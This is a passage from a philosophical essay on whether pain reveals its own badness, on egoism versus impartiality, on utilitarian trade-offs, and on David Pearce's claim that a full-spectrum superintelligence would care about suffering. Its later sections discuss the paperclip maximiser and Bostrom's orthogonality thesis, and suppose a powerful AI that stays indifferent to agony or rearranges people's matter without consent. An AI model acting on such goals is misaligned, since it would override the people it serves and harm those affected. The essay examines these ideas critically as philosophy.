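*Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade* also gives some reason to doubt that blocking opioids simply removes pleasure. In that study, naloxone made healthy people find gentle brushing about 10 per cent more pleasant. Opioids may not be the only chemicals involved in masochism, either. Wuyts (2022), in *BDSM*, found that after a session submissive partners had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol and of endocannabinoids, the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Pearce's prediction is plausible but remains a guess.

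Even if the blocker ended the enjoyment, the interpretation would depend on its other effects. If the pain stayed as unpleasant as before, that would support Pearce's view that a reward had been outweighing it. If the pain became more unpleasant, the opioids might have been keeping it from hurting much to begin with. And if the blocker dulled sexual pleasure of every kind, the result would be weak evidence about pain.

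### What would count against the realist?

Each reply is reasonable in some cases, but together they could protect the disclosure claim from any counterevidence. If a man says he enjoys being whipped, the realist can answer that it isn't really unpleasant for him. If he insists that it is, she can say that a greater pleasure outweighs it. If he reports no such pleasure, she can suggest that he wants relief or meaning, perhaps without realising it. If she chooses her reply only after hearing his report, the fact that the claim fits the report is no evidence that the claim is true.

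Pearce could limit his claim to agony, since Klein's own theory implies that people stop enjoying pain once they can't bear it. This restriction is fair if "agony" means pain above a level that researchers fix in advance, but if it means pain that nobody could enjoy, the claim is true by definition.

The realist can avoid the problem by committing to one explanation of a given case before seeing the results. Rainville used hypnotic suggestions to make hot water less unpleasant while the pain stayed about as intense. The same method could test the two main explanations. Suppose hypnotists used it on people who enjoy a painful massage. If the massage was never unpleasant for them, the suggestion should make little difference. If a separate pleasure was outweighing the unpleasantness, they should enjoy the massage more. On Klein's theory they should enjoy it less, because it would no longer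 take them near the edge of what they can bear.

None of these results would refute the disclosure claim, because a person can enjoy something and still recognise that part of it is bad. A counterexample would require someone who rated a pain as severely unpleasant, on a scale that measures only unpleasantness, and reported no pleasure, relief or purpose that could make up for it. Researchers would also need to check that he was not depressed, confused or punishing himself. If he repeatedly chose that pain over an hour of ordinary comfort, and sincerely said while it lasted that he could find nothing bad about it, the realist should give up the claim that such pain reveals its badness to everyone who feels it.

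## Does the badness of my suffering give everyone a reason to end it?

Even if agony reveals its badness to whoever feels it, each person feels only her own. The burned cook may know directly that her pain is bad, but the dishwasher only hears her scream. This difficulty came up in a discussion between Pearce, Metaphysician Undercover and other members of the Philosophy Forum. One member, the hedonist TheHedoMinimalist, would tell anyone who doubted that suffering is bad to put his hand on a hot stove, but this could convince the doubter only that his own suffering is bad. TheHedoMinimalist is "mostly an ethical egoist". Ethical egoists think that each person ultimately has reason to pursue only his or her own happiness.

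The cook may learn from acquaintance what pain is like, but acquaintance doesn't set the limits of her reasons. She doesn't yet feel tomorrow's pain from the burn, any more than she feels the dishwasher's backache. If she had reason to care only about suffering she was acquainted with, she would have reason to care only about the present moment, which is narrower than egoism. She would then never have a reason to do anything. Even cold water takes a second or two to work, and by then the pain it relieves is no longer the pain she felt when she reached for the tap. So anyone who thinks she has a reason to cool her arm already accepts that a pain nobody feels yet can be a reason to act. An egoist needs some other ground for including her own future pains and leaving out everyone else's.

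### Nagel's burns ward

Thomas Nagel argued in a 1979 lecture for The Tanner Lectures on Human Values that pain is simply bad, and not just bad for the person who has it. He imagines a man in hospital who has been severely burned in a fire. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But the man asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls this question crazy and answers that the neighbour's pain gives the man a reason because it is just as awful as his own.

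Nagel also tries to show how odd it would be if pain gave a reason only to the person in pain. A woman with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin. But when she considered her situation from outside, she would have to say that there was no reason for her to have one, because her relief would be worth nothing except to her. Nagel admits that this position isn't contradictory. But he finds it self-evident that pain is impersonally bad, so he has nothing more certain to support that claim with, and he thinks the burden of proof is on people who deny it.

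Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel needs everyone's pain to be not only equally awful but also awful in an agent-neutral way. By analogy, two men can have equally large debts although each has to repay only his own.

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, tries to supply what is missing. He argues that a sufferer's awareness of how bad her pain is doesn't essentially involve the thought that it is *hers*. She could still recognize its badness even if she lost all conception of herself as distinct from other people. He concludes that someone considering her pain from outside can adopt the same attitude and judge that "this experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it".

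Rachels accepts Nagel's conclusion but doesn't think this argument establishes it, because a woman who had lost the concept of herself might only have lost track of whom the pain was bad for. His proposed repair starts from the sufferer's evidence. When she is in severe pain, *this pain* seems bad to her, and the fact that it is hers is incidental. She has a reason to end it because doing so would stop something bad. But the pain would be "just as stopped" if somebody else ended it, so other people have the same reason.

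This version is better than Nagel's because it starts from the egoist's own experience rather than from an impersonal standpoint that she might refuse to take. But it still relies too much on what the sufferer leaves out of her thought. A child who has never left her valley can see that it is raining without thinking about the valley, and it may be raining only there. Similarly, "this is bad" might be true only relative to the person who feels it, even if she never thinks of herself.

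Hookom (2011), in *But What Kind of Badness*, questions why onlookers should adopt the sufferer's attitude. Pain distorts people's judgment, which is partly why torturers use it. Someone in agony can feel that nothing matters except making the pain stop, and the conviction that everyone ought to care may be part of the same exaggeration. The burned man will probably still say his pain was awful after he has healed, so this distortion is not a good reason to doubt that it was. But he could still be wrong about what reasons his pain gives the man in the next bed.

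### Sidgwick's egoist

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but he did not think he could refute egoism. As Rachels explains, Sidgwick distinguished two claims an egoist might make. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, a utilitarian can reply that an equal amount of anyone else's happiness must be just as good. But the egoist may claim only that he ought to aim at his own happiness. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick called the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental", and he could not see how to prove that it shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at. The only rational way left to persuade this egoist is to show that he will be happiest if he aims at everyone's happiness.

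This egoist can accept everything Pearce and Rawlette say about the felt badness of pain. He agrees that the cook's burn is dreadful and that she has a conclusive reason to cool it, but he denies that her pain gives him a reason to help, since he is not the one feeling it.

However, Sidgwick thought that egoism should be challenged too. People usually ask for proof that they should care about everyone's happiness, but assume that they should care about their own. If a utilitarian has to explain why anyone should give something up for another person, an egoist ought to explain why anyone should give something up now for their own future. The egoist's natural answer is that the future happiness will be *his*. This answer relies on personal identity, and his opponents can ask why that should matter so much.

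David Brink has argued that because people are separate, it is unreasonable to expect them to make sacrifices without compensation. Rachels doubts this, and asks why the separateness of the sexes doesn't then make it unreasonable to expect a man to make sacrifices that benefit only women. The cases differ, because a woman who sits in a dentist's chair today will herself enjoy having healthy teeth, whereas a man gets nothing from another man's comfort. But pointing this out only says what compensation is, and doesn't explain why it is unreasonable to expect sacrifices without it.

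Rawlette attacks the egoist's position more directly in chapter 5 of the dissertation she wrote as Hewitt. She thinks the "ought-not-to-be-ness" she finds in pain contains no reference to any person or action. It gives people reasons only when they learn what would cause or prevent the pain. If the dishwasher is as well placed as the cook to turn on the tap, he has as much reason to do so as she does, other things being equal. He would have less reason only if some further fact favoured a person's own experiences, and Rawlette thinks nobody has plausibly explained what such a fact could be or how anyone could know it. It would therefore be arbitrary for him to disregard the cook's pain because it is hers.

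Her argument is valid if felt badness is an "ought" addressed to nobody in particular. But she supports that description by introspection, and concedes that other people's introspection may support a different one. An egoist might find that the "ought" in his pain seems to be addressed only to him.

She also denies that personal identity is deep enough to support egoism. She borrows Derek Parfit's case in which surgeons replace some number of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's at the age of 30. He survives if they replace none and doesn't if they replace all of them, but it is hard to believe that replacing any single cell would end his life. So if a future pain gives Parfit a reason to prevent it only when it will be his, either replacing one cell removes that reason or the reason weakens gradually as the resulting person becomes less like him. Rawlette considers both options arbitrary.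 On her view, a future person's resemblance to Parfit is as irrelevant to the badness of that person's pain as the colour of their shirts.

The comparison with shirts is a little unfair, since memories and intentions connect a person to her future and clothing doesn't. An egoist could accept that reasons fade as these connections weaken. He would then have to say that a woman of thirty has less reason to prevent her agony at eighty than equal agony next week, even if both are certain. This position is unattractive but not absurd. Parfit's cases make egoism look less like common sense and undermine Sidgwick's view that the distinction between persons is fundamental. But they don't refute an egoist who accepts these consequences.

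Korsgaard suggests another way one person's pain could give someone else a reason to act. She thinks values are intersubjective, arising from the relations between people, rather than subjective or objective. The dishwasher might then owe the cook his help because of their relation to each other. This could be true, but it wouldn't support the impartiality claim as hedonic value realists understand it, because his reason wouldn't come from the badness of her pain alone.

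### Is anyone special?

Pearce argues that agony and despair are "inherently disvaluable" for him, that science suggests he isn't special, and that they are therefore disvaluable for all sentient beings anywhere. Metaphysician Undercover objects that people are all distinct, and that torturers value other people's agony. The second objection doesn't refute Pearce's argument, because a torturer can value his victim's agony and still find his own unbearable.

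When TheHedoMinimalist raised egoism, Pearce replied that it conflicts with the scientific view of the world. In physics, no one's here and now is special, and other people's suffering is no less real because he can't feel it. This is a good reply to a solipsist, who thinks that only his own mind exists. But Sidgwick's egoist accepts that other minds exist and that his own isn't special. He holds that every person should pursue their own happiness. If Pearce's agony is bad for Pearce, and Pearce is like everyone else, it follows that each person's agony is bad for that person, but not that the cook's agony gives the dishwasher a reason to help. Pearce sometimes writes that agony is disvaluable "for anyone, anywhere", which could mean either that it is bad for whoever feels it or that it gives everyone a reason to end it. He also appeals to mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel touches they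 see on other people's bodies, but most people have no such access to anyone else's pain.

TheHedoMinimalist also suggests that if there is a 10 per cent chance that other people can't suffer, a person has that much more reason to prioritise her own suffering. A completely impartial altruist could agree without treating her own pain as more important. She would discount other people's pain because it might not exist, just as she would discount a cry for help that might be a recording.

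Arnold Zuboff and Daniel Kolak have defended a much more radical answer, that there is only one subject of experience and everyone is that subject. On this view, the cook's pain is the dishwasher's pain too, although the dishwasher doesn't feel it while he is standing by the sink. Split-brain patients make this easier to imagine. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, a patient may have two streams of consciousness, neither of which includes the other's experiences, and it is natural to say that both belong to him. So an experience that is missing from one stream may still belong to the same subject. Zuboff also argues from probability. On the ordinary view, a person's existence was very unlikely, because it required one particular sperm to meet one particular egg, and the same was true of all her ancestors. If she is everyone, she would have existed no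 matter who was born.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because her existence would be equally certain if every possible person existed somewhere as a separate subject. The split-brain cases don't settle the matter either, since Rawlette follows Parfit in drawing nearly the opposite conclusion from them, that there is no subject beyond the connected experiences. And even if Zuboff and Kolak are right, the egoist can keep his egoism. He should help the cook because he *is* the cook, and nobody has shown him that a pain that wasn't his could matter to him.

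None of these arguments forces Sidgwick's egoist to give up his position. He seemed to have the advantage of relying only on what each person knows directly, but he lacks it, because he too counts pains he isn't feeling. If badness is a quality of the experience itself, it is simpler to say that anyone who can end the experience has some reason to do so than to add a rule that only the person having it does. A realist can therefore reasonably accept the impartiality claim, although the cook doesn't learn it by being burned.

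### Two kinds of utilitarian

Someone who accepts that all suffering is impersonally bad still has to decide how much it counts against other things. Nagel thought that other values mattered too. Rawlette and Pearce think that only pleasant and unpleasant experience ultimately matters, but they reach very different conclusions.

Rawlette is a classical utilitarian, who thinks that people should produce the greatest total of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. Writing as Hewitt, she argues that this follows from what felt value is. Each good or bad experience is itself a reason, and its importance doesn't depend on a principle. Pennies at the four corners of a table add up to four pennies, and the last is worth as much as the first. She thinks one more happy life likewise always adds its full value to the world. She accepts that an enormous population whose lives were barely worth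 living could therefore be better than a smaller, much happier one. She doubts that this would ever matter in practice, because the resources needed for so many people would produce more happiness if fewer people shared them.

Pearce describes himself in Pearce and Joy as a lexical negative utilitarian, meaning that he thinks happiness matters only when two outcomes contain equal amounts of suffering. He says that negative utilitarians will always walk away from Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a basement.

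Suppose a world contains one person at −100 and a thousand people at +1 each. The total is 1,000 − 100 = +900, so a classical utilitarian thinks this world is better than an empty one, which scores zero. Pearce thinks the empty world is better because nobody in it suffers. He would still think so if the other world had a million more happy people, or if the one person's suffering were reduced from −100 to −1.

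There are also positions in between. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that pain is a greater bad than an equally intense pleasure is a good. If the numbers measure intensity, and each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, the value of this world is 1,000 − 100*w*. The world is better than nothing if *w* is less than 10 and worse if it is more. A classical utilitarian sets *w* at 1. Pearce's view doesn't correspond to any value of *w*, because enough happy people could outweigh the suffering at any finite *w*.

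Rachels accepts that pleasure and pain have agent-neutral value but doubts that outcomes can be ranked by totaling that value. He argues that one outcome can be hedonically better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If he is right, totals cannot represent which outcomes are better, because totals always fall into a single order.

### Can anyone feel the exchange rate?

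If experiencing pleasure and pain revealed their value, we might expect it also to reveal how much of one makes up for the other. Rawlette admits that people may know one pleasure was more intense than another without knowing whether it was twice or ten times as intense. To compare the two directly, they would have to remember one accurately while experiencing the other. Rawlette still thinks there is a fact of the matter, and that researchers can estimate it by combining many people's reports with data on their behaviour and brain activity.

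Such evidence could show roughly how intense people's feelings are, but it is harder to see how it could establish *w*. In the example, the world is worth +800 if *w* is 2 and −1,000 if *w* is 20. Rawlette would say there is no further question, because the intensity of a bad feeling just is how bad it is. But that reply works only if a unit of felt badness is the same size as a unit of felt goodness, and nobody can check this by comparing an agony directly with a delight.

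People's choices don't settle it either. Pearce shares the intuition that the worst suffering is far worse than the best pleasure is good, but has doubts about it. He points out that people go through ordeals for sex, and that starving rats that refuse to cross an electrified grid for food will cross it to stimulate their own reward systems. The rats' behaviour shows how strongly the stimulation attracts them, but Berridge's work on "wanting" and "liking" suggests that this may be a poor guide to how much they enjoy it.

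Direct experience of both extremes might not help. A woman under torture may be certain that no amount of later happiness could make up for it. A year later, on a good day, she may be glad she lived through it. Hookom would suspect that pain distorted her first judgment, but comfort and a fading memory could just as easily distort her second, and she is never fully acquainted with both extremes at once.

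Pearce's position also contains a tension. He holds that the pleasure-pain axis discloses value, so bliss should reveal its goodness much as agony reveals its badness. Yet he thinks that no amount of bliss can justify the faintest disappointment. He may be right, but no one could discover this by feeling bliss or disappointment.

### Does abolition follow?

Rawlette and Pearce would both want a doctor to raise the person at −100 to zero if everyone else stayed as they were. But suppose the cure lowers the well-being of each of the other thousand people by half a point. The total falls from +900 to +500, so a classical utilitarian should leave the sufferer as he is, while Pearce would cure him. Classical utilitarians can therefore support abolition only if replacing suffering with well-being doesn't reduce happiness elsewhere too much. Pearce hopes that it won't reduce it at all, because gradients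 of bliss could serve the functions that pain serves now. If he is right, classical utilitarians have excellent reason to join him, but they might not want to stop there. Pearce warns that their theory could require replacing even a blissful civilisation with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Negative utilitarianism supports abolition without that condition, but it also seems to support ending all life, since the dead don't suffer. Pearce knows this objection and says he has no such plans. He can also say that a blissful world is better than an empty one, because happiness decides between worlds that contain no suffering. But he expects abolishing suffering to take at least several centuries, and billions of creatures will suffer in the meantime. A sudden and painless end to all life would prevent that suffering, so on his theory it would be better than even a successful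 abolitionist project. Pearce replies that the world has no off switch, which is a good reason not to look for one but doesn't explain why pressing one would be wrong.

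## Why do abolitionists expect a superintelligence to care about suffering?

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that a true superintelligence would know that agony is bad and that its badness gives everyone a reason to end it, and would act on that knowledge. This needs an argument because, even if agony is bad in this way, a mind far more intelligent than any human being might not know it, or might know it and do nothing. Pearce admits that intelligence and benevolence seem separate, since some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care. But he thinks IQ tests measure only one part of intelligence, and that the sociopath has failed to understand something.

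Pearce makes the argument in pieces, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence adequately represents every fundamental feature of reality.
2. First-person experience, including agony, is a fundamental feature of reality.
3. A mind can represent agony adequately only by feeling it.
4. No mind that feels agony can be indifferent to it.
5. A superintelligence is unbiased, so it gives its own experience no special importance.
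6. Therefore, a superintelligence will care about everyone's agony and try to end it.

He calls such a mind a "full-spectrum superintelligence" because it understands both the physical world and every kind of experience. His criteria include unified experience, skill at taking other points of view, and a way to tell what matters from what is trivial. A machine could therefore outperform people at mathematics and engineering without being superintelligent in his sense.

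The conclusion may also fail to reassure people who would prefer to stay as they are. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want human beings to continue in their present form. He says it could never wantonly hurt anyone, but that it might rearrange a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

### Must a mind feel agony to understand it?

Pearce supports premise 3 with a story about a tribe of brilliant reasoners who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences. He is sure they are important but can't convince the others, who have no idea what he is talking about. They will never work out what seeing is like, however well they reason. A mind that had never suffered would presumably miss something about suffering too, as Kahane's neurologist did before she touched the stove.

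This is plausible, but it supports a weaker premise than the one Pearce needs. It suggests that a mind must have felt agony at some time, not that it must feel agony whenever it thinks about agony. A woman who gave birth ten years ago knows what labour was like and can think about it without being in pain. Premise 4 covers only minds that *feel* agony, so we can't infer from it how she will respond to a stranger's labour.

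If Pearce says that her memory is too faint to count as adequate, then a superintelligence would have to undergo, at full strength, all the agony it represents, including that of billions of animals. That is hard to reconcile with the blissful minds he hopes for. He wants biotechnology to make unpleasant experience physically impossible, and in Pearce and Joy he adds that it could ultimately become inconceivable. If premise 3 is true, minds that can't suffer can't adequately represent agony. This wouldn't matter if no suffering remained anywhere, but Pearce also suggests that a superintelligence might relieve suffering throughout the part of the universe it can reach. His posthumans would have to either keep some capacity to suffer or rely on other creatures' testimony that agony is bad, and if that testimony is enough, premise 3 is false.

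For premise 4, Pearce gives the example of a hand in a fire. People pull the hand out without first deriving an "ought" from an "is", because "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state" is part of the experience. He imagines a superintelligence acting similarly on behalf of every suffering creature within its reach. But this reflex protects a person's own hand, and Pearce points out that everyone could seek their own happiness without anyone seeking happiness for all. He needs something to connect other creatures' pain to the superintelligence's motives, and he models this connection on a rare human condition.

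### People who feel what they see

People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel the touches they see on others, and people with mirror-pain synaesthesia feel pain when they see someone hurt. Most people's brains also respond to the sight of another person's pain, but this usually produces no conscious sensation (Banissy and Ward, 2013, *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*).

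In his slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce calls mirror-touch synaesthetes "hyper-empathetic" and suggests that parents may one day be able to give their children the trait genetically. He thinks that people can't wantonly hurt others if they feel the pain as their own. He expects a superintelligence with a perfected form of mirror-touch synaesthesia to understand a person's feelings better than she does herself.

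The slides cite a 2007 study of ten synaesthetes, who scored higher than other people on the emotional reactivity part of an empathy questionnaire but not on the questionnaire as a whole. *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016) compared 46 synaesthetes with 46 people without synaesthesia. The synaesthetes scored no higher on the questionnaire, including the emotional reactivity part, and were no better at recognising emotions in photographs. They scored lower on social skills, averaging 6.45 compared with 8.24.

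How mirror-pain synaesthetes treat other people matters more than their questionnaire scores, and the evidence on their behaviour supports Pearce more. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, showed 31 women videos of another woman receiving electric shocks or being hit on the hand with a belt. The participants believed they were watching live video from the next room. On each of 60 trials they received six credits, and each credit they gave up made the next shock or blow one point weaker on a ten-point scale. The 13 synaesthetes, who said they felt other people's pain in their own bodies, gave up 3.32 credits on average, while the other 18 women gave up 1.94. The synaesthetes' donations also rose more steeply as the pain got worse.

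That difference is large, but the sacrifice was small, since each credit was worth only ten cents. The researchers also waited until the end to ask who had mirror-pain experiences, and a woman who had just been generous might have been more willing to say yes. When they grouped the participants by a more detailed questionnaire, the difference shrank. In an earlier experiment, synaesthetes also gave more money to a stranger who wasn't in pain, so their generosity may not depend on feeling the other person's pain.

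Even if feeling another person's pain motivates people, it might motivate them to get away. *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress* distinguishes concern for the sufferer, which tends to lead to helping, from personal distress, which is associated with withdrawal. In *Individual Differences in Vicarious Pain Perception*, people who felt others' pain reported more helping but not more avoidance. But people can't easily switch off this feeling, whereas a superintelligence that could redesign itself might find removing it easier than rescuing everyone who suffers.

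Pearce also needs mirror-touch synaesthesia to be a form of knowledge, but the studies support this less well. Baron-Cohen and colleagues showed 44 synaesthetes clips of people being touched and of a fan, a lamp and a speaker being touched. The synaesthetes rated their own sensations at 1.48 out of 5 for the people and 1.10 for the objects. A lamp feels nothing, so someone who feels a touch on her cheek when she sees a hand on a lamp isn't representing the lamp's experience. People who feel others' pain also have lower pain thresholds than most, according to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*. They may therefore feel another person's injury as if it were their own, which could be worse than it feels to the injured person.

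*Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* describes two explanations of the condition, which may both be true. One is that the brain regions that process bodily sensation are overactive. The other is that synaesthetes have trouble distinguishing themselves from other people, and so attribute other people's experiences to themselves. If the second explanation is right, synaesthetes may be kind partly because they mistake other people's pain for their own, which an unbiased mind would not do.

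Pearce allows that today's synaesthetes have only a primitive version of the capacity he has in mind. That is a fair reply, but it means we can infer little from their behaviour about how a mind with the perfected version would behave.

In 2019, G Gordon Worley III commented on a blog's excerpt from Pearce's paper, *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, that humans empathise because they understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. A superintelligence might model other minds differently and never feel what they feel. The blog's author, algekalipso, replied that such a system wouldn't be a *full-spectrum* intelligence, because it would understand other points of view less well than people do. He conceded that an AI with no experience at all could still take over the world. His reply defends Pearce's conclusion only for full-spectrum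 superintelligences, which may care about suffering. The most powerful agents might not be full-spectrum.

### Why Pearce excludes digital computers

Pearce excludes the AI systems that people are now building, because he thinks no ordinary digital computer can be a subject of experience, whatever program it runs. His reason is the binding problem, which is to explain how the brain combines the activity of many separate cells into one experience. For example, a woman watching a red bus go by experiences its colour, shape and movement together, as a single moving object.

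In Pearce and Joy, Pearce imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a tiny speck of experience and then running the program as before. He thinks this would produce many specks but no mind, however fast or complicated the program was. Brains would have the same problem if their cells were similarly separate, so he proposes that brains unify experience through quantum coherence, in which the parts of a system share a single physical state. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that heat would destroy such a state in the brain within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. Pearce thinks that very rapid sequences of these states could still make up a unified experience, and that physicists could test the idea by looking for interference patterns in nervous tissue.

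If Pearce is right, an AI on a digital computer could fill the world with bliss or agony "without any understanding of what it was really doing". His prediction of benevolence therefore applies to "our neurochipped and genetically-enhanced descendants" and gives no reason to expect large language models or their digital successors to care about anyone.

In 2012, he thought this ignorance would also be a practical weakness, because a computer that couldn't understand minds from the inside would struggle to predict people, and cunning humans could outwit it. By 2025, he said generative AI had surprised him and would soon argue for abolitionism more convincingly than he could. If a system can argue that well about suffering without feeling any, not knowing what agony is like must be less of a handicap than he had supposed.

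He may also be wrong about binding. He says the abolitionist project would be transformed if digital computers could have unified minds that feel pleasure and pain. His argument might then apply to some of these computers, which might also need rescuing from suffering.

### Would a paperclip maximiser stop?

Pearce defended his view in 2013 on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, in the comments on crazy88's *Decision Theory FAQ*, a co-written introduction to the theory of rational choice. The commenters were discussing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Pearce asked whether a mind could grasp what unbearable agony is like and still find it more rewarding to make another paperclip. Another commenter, Wedrifid, said that it could. He argued that the maximiser would be able to understand agony if this helped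 it make paperclips, and that it would be indifferent because it cared only about paperclips, not because it failed to understand agony.

Pearce answered that someone who tries to build a perpetual motion machine hasn't grasped the second law of thermodynamics, and would stop if he did. Likewise, Pearce said, a maximiser consumed by unbearable agony would stop making paperclips. Wedrifid called this a terrible analogy and offered another. An engineer who designs microchips could learn to understand analytic cubism if someone paid her to, but otherwise it would only distract her from her work.

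Wedrifid is right about the second law. The inventor gives up because the law shows that he can't have what he wants, whereas nothing about agony shows that the maximiser can't have more paperclips. Pearce's analogy also treats knowing about agony and being in it as the same thing. A novelist with a kidney stone will stop writing, but she doesn't learn from the pain that the novel isn't worth finishing, and she may return to it the next day. A maximiser in agony might similarly stop because it couldn't concentrate, then remove the cause of the pain and go back to making paperclips.

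Another commenter, CCC, asked why a maximiser would mind pain at all, since pain doesn't reduce the number of paperclips. Pearce insisted that even a paperclip maximiser couldn't be indifferent to agony. He tried to imagine how a mind with two separate scales of value, one for pleasure and pain and the other for paperclips, would choose between them, but admitted that he was floundering. CCC replied that the choice would depend on the weight given to each, and that a mind that valued paperclips a million times more than pleasure would hardly be affected by pleasure and pain. This is a serious problem for Pearce's argument even if premise 4 is true, because a mind can care about agony and still care much more about something else.

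Pearce conceded in the discussion that nothing guarantees that a mind better at taking other perspectives will act accordingly, though he thought it more likely to. He also agreed that if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is probably true. But he continued to defend convergence for biological minds that feel pleasure and pain.

A paperclip maximiser by definition cares only about paperclips, but Pearce's critics hadn't shown that anything fitting that definition could also fully grasp agony. Wedrifid simply asserted that it could. Pearce begs the question in the opposite direction when he writes that anyone who thinks your agony doesn't matter "hasn't adequately represented the first-person perspective in question". That makes it true by definition that anyone who fully grasps agony is motivated by it.

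However, critics worried about what a superintelligence would do need only show that a system could be powerful and indifferent to suffering. Whether it also deserves to be called superintelligent is less urgent. One critic supposed, for the sake of argument, that a paperclip maximiser must feel pleasure and pain in order to predict creatures that do, and pointed out that it could still go on maximising paperclips.

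### Does the feeling itself motivate?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared Pearce's view when he was young, tried to explain its appeal. He argued that when people introspect on happiness, they mistake their own mind's record of being motivated for a property of happiness, so happiness seems desirable in itself. On Yudkowsky's account, Pearce then uses his own empathy to imagine another mind that fully understands this feeling. Because the feeling is, in effect, his brain's code for "compelled to do that", Pearce imagines the other mind as compelled too. Yudkowsky still thinks a happy universe is better than one full of paperclips, but he denies that this truth would motivate every mind that knew it.

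This explains well how Pearce could find his view obvious even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Yudkowsky assumes that feelings reduce to non-mental facts, and argues that someone who had carried out the reduction could design a mind that has all the information and doesn't care. His argument therefore depends on a theory of consciousness that Pearce rejects, since Pearce thinks that experience is what the physical world is fundamentally made of.

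Pearce objected that happiness can't just be motivation, because bliss can occur without desire. Heroin reportedly has this effect, and researchers such as Berridge, who studies liking and wanting, can separate bliss from desire in the brain. Yudkowsky replied that the heroin user may want nothing while the drug lasts, but afterwards the thought of the bliss makes him want more. He added that a being who had permanently lost all desire might not be happy at all, and that people who imagine being like that could be misled because they imagine it with minds that still want things.

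The first answer is reasonable, but the second is hard to test, because such a being would have no wish to tell anyone how it felt. Pearce's objection also weakens his own argument more than Yudkowsky's. If a mind can feel perfect bliss without wanting anything, then feeling something valuable doesn't by itself motivate it. He could say that agony is different, since a person in bliss may already have all she wants, while a person in agony lacks relief. That is plausible, but it is an extra claim about agony that examples of bliss can't support.

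Another participant, who was more sympathetic to Pearce, thought that much of the dispute depended on two questions. The first was whether experiences such as anguish motivate by their nature, or whether someone could feel anguish without wanting it to stop. The philosopher David Lewis described an imaginary man with "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual causes and effects. People who think that such a state wouldn't be pain will find premise 4 easier to accept.

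The second question was whether a mind must feel a state to know all the facts about it. Perhaps one kind of experience could accurately represent another, as a weather map uses red for heat without being hot. If so, a superintelligence could learn everything about a cow's distress without being distressed, and premise 3 would be false. Pearce would answer that the map leaves out what heat feels like, which is the fact in dispute. Neither he nor his critics can just assume their own answer to whether a complete description must include the feeling. The blind tribe example doesn't settle it, because it shows only that *some* descriptions leave the feeling out.

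Even if both answers favoured Pearce, the feeling might be confined to one part of the system. The same participant asked whether a mind that simulated conscious creatures would be conscious only in the sense of having small copies of them inside it. Suppose a planning system runs a detailed simulation of a burned cook to predict what she will do next. If the simulation is conscious, a second cook is now in pain and wants it to stop. The planner can record that she reaches for the tap and carry on with its plans. Pearce had described a superintelligence as having a pleasure-pain axis "at least in one of its modules", and this system fits that description.

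He could reply that the planner doesn't understand the cook's pain unless a single mind both feels the pain and does the planning. His views on binding matter most here, because in a unified mind the pain and the plans would belong to the same subject. But he would have to explain why a powerful mind must be unified in this way. A designer who wanted paperclips would have good reason to keep the cook's pain away from the part that makes decisions.

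## If suffering is objectively bad, could an agent still value something else?

Suppose the value claim is true, so the cook's burn is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. An agent that leaves her burning to make one more paperclip then chooses the worse outcome. But people often choose worse outcomes, so this doesn't show that such an agent couldn't exist, or that it would change its mind if it were more intelligent.

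### Clever minds with odd goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence the goal its designers want might be hard in practice.

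David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and still act as it did before. But Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might acquire a motivating belief but have a desire strong enough to override it. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating belief. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

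He gives moral realists a similar answer. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty full comprehension requires. If people learn that suffering is bad only by suffering, that faculty is the capacity to suffer, and a machine that felt nothing would lack it. So hedonic value realism and the orthogonality thesis can both be true.

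Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that if people can build intelligent machines at all, they could build ones with almost any goal. He sets moral realism aside because philosophers can't currently settle it with evidence. He starts from human goals, which already range from sainthood to serial murder. If people can build a machine as capable as a human, they can presumably give it any goal that some human has had, and could then modify that goal. Armstrong imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is speculative.

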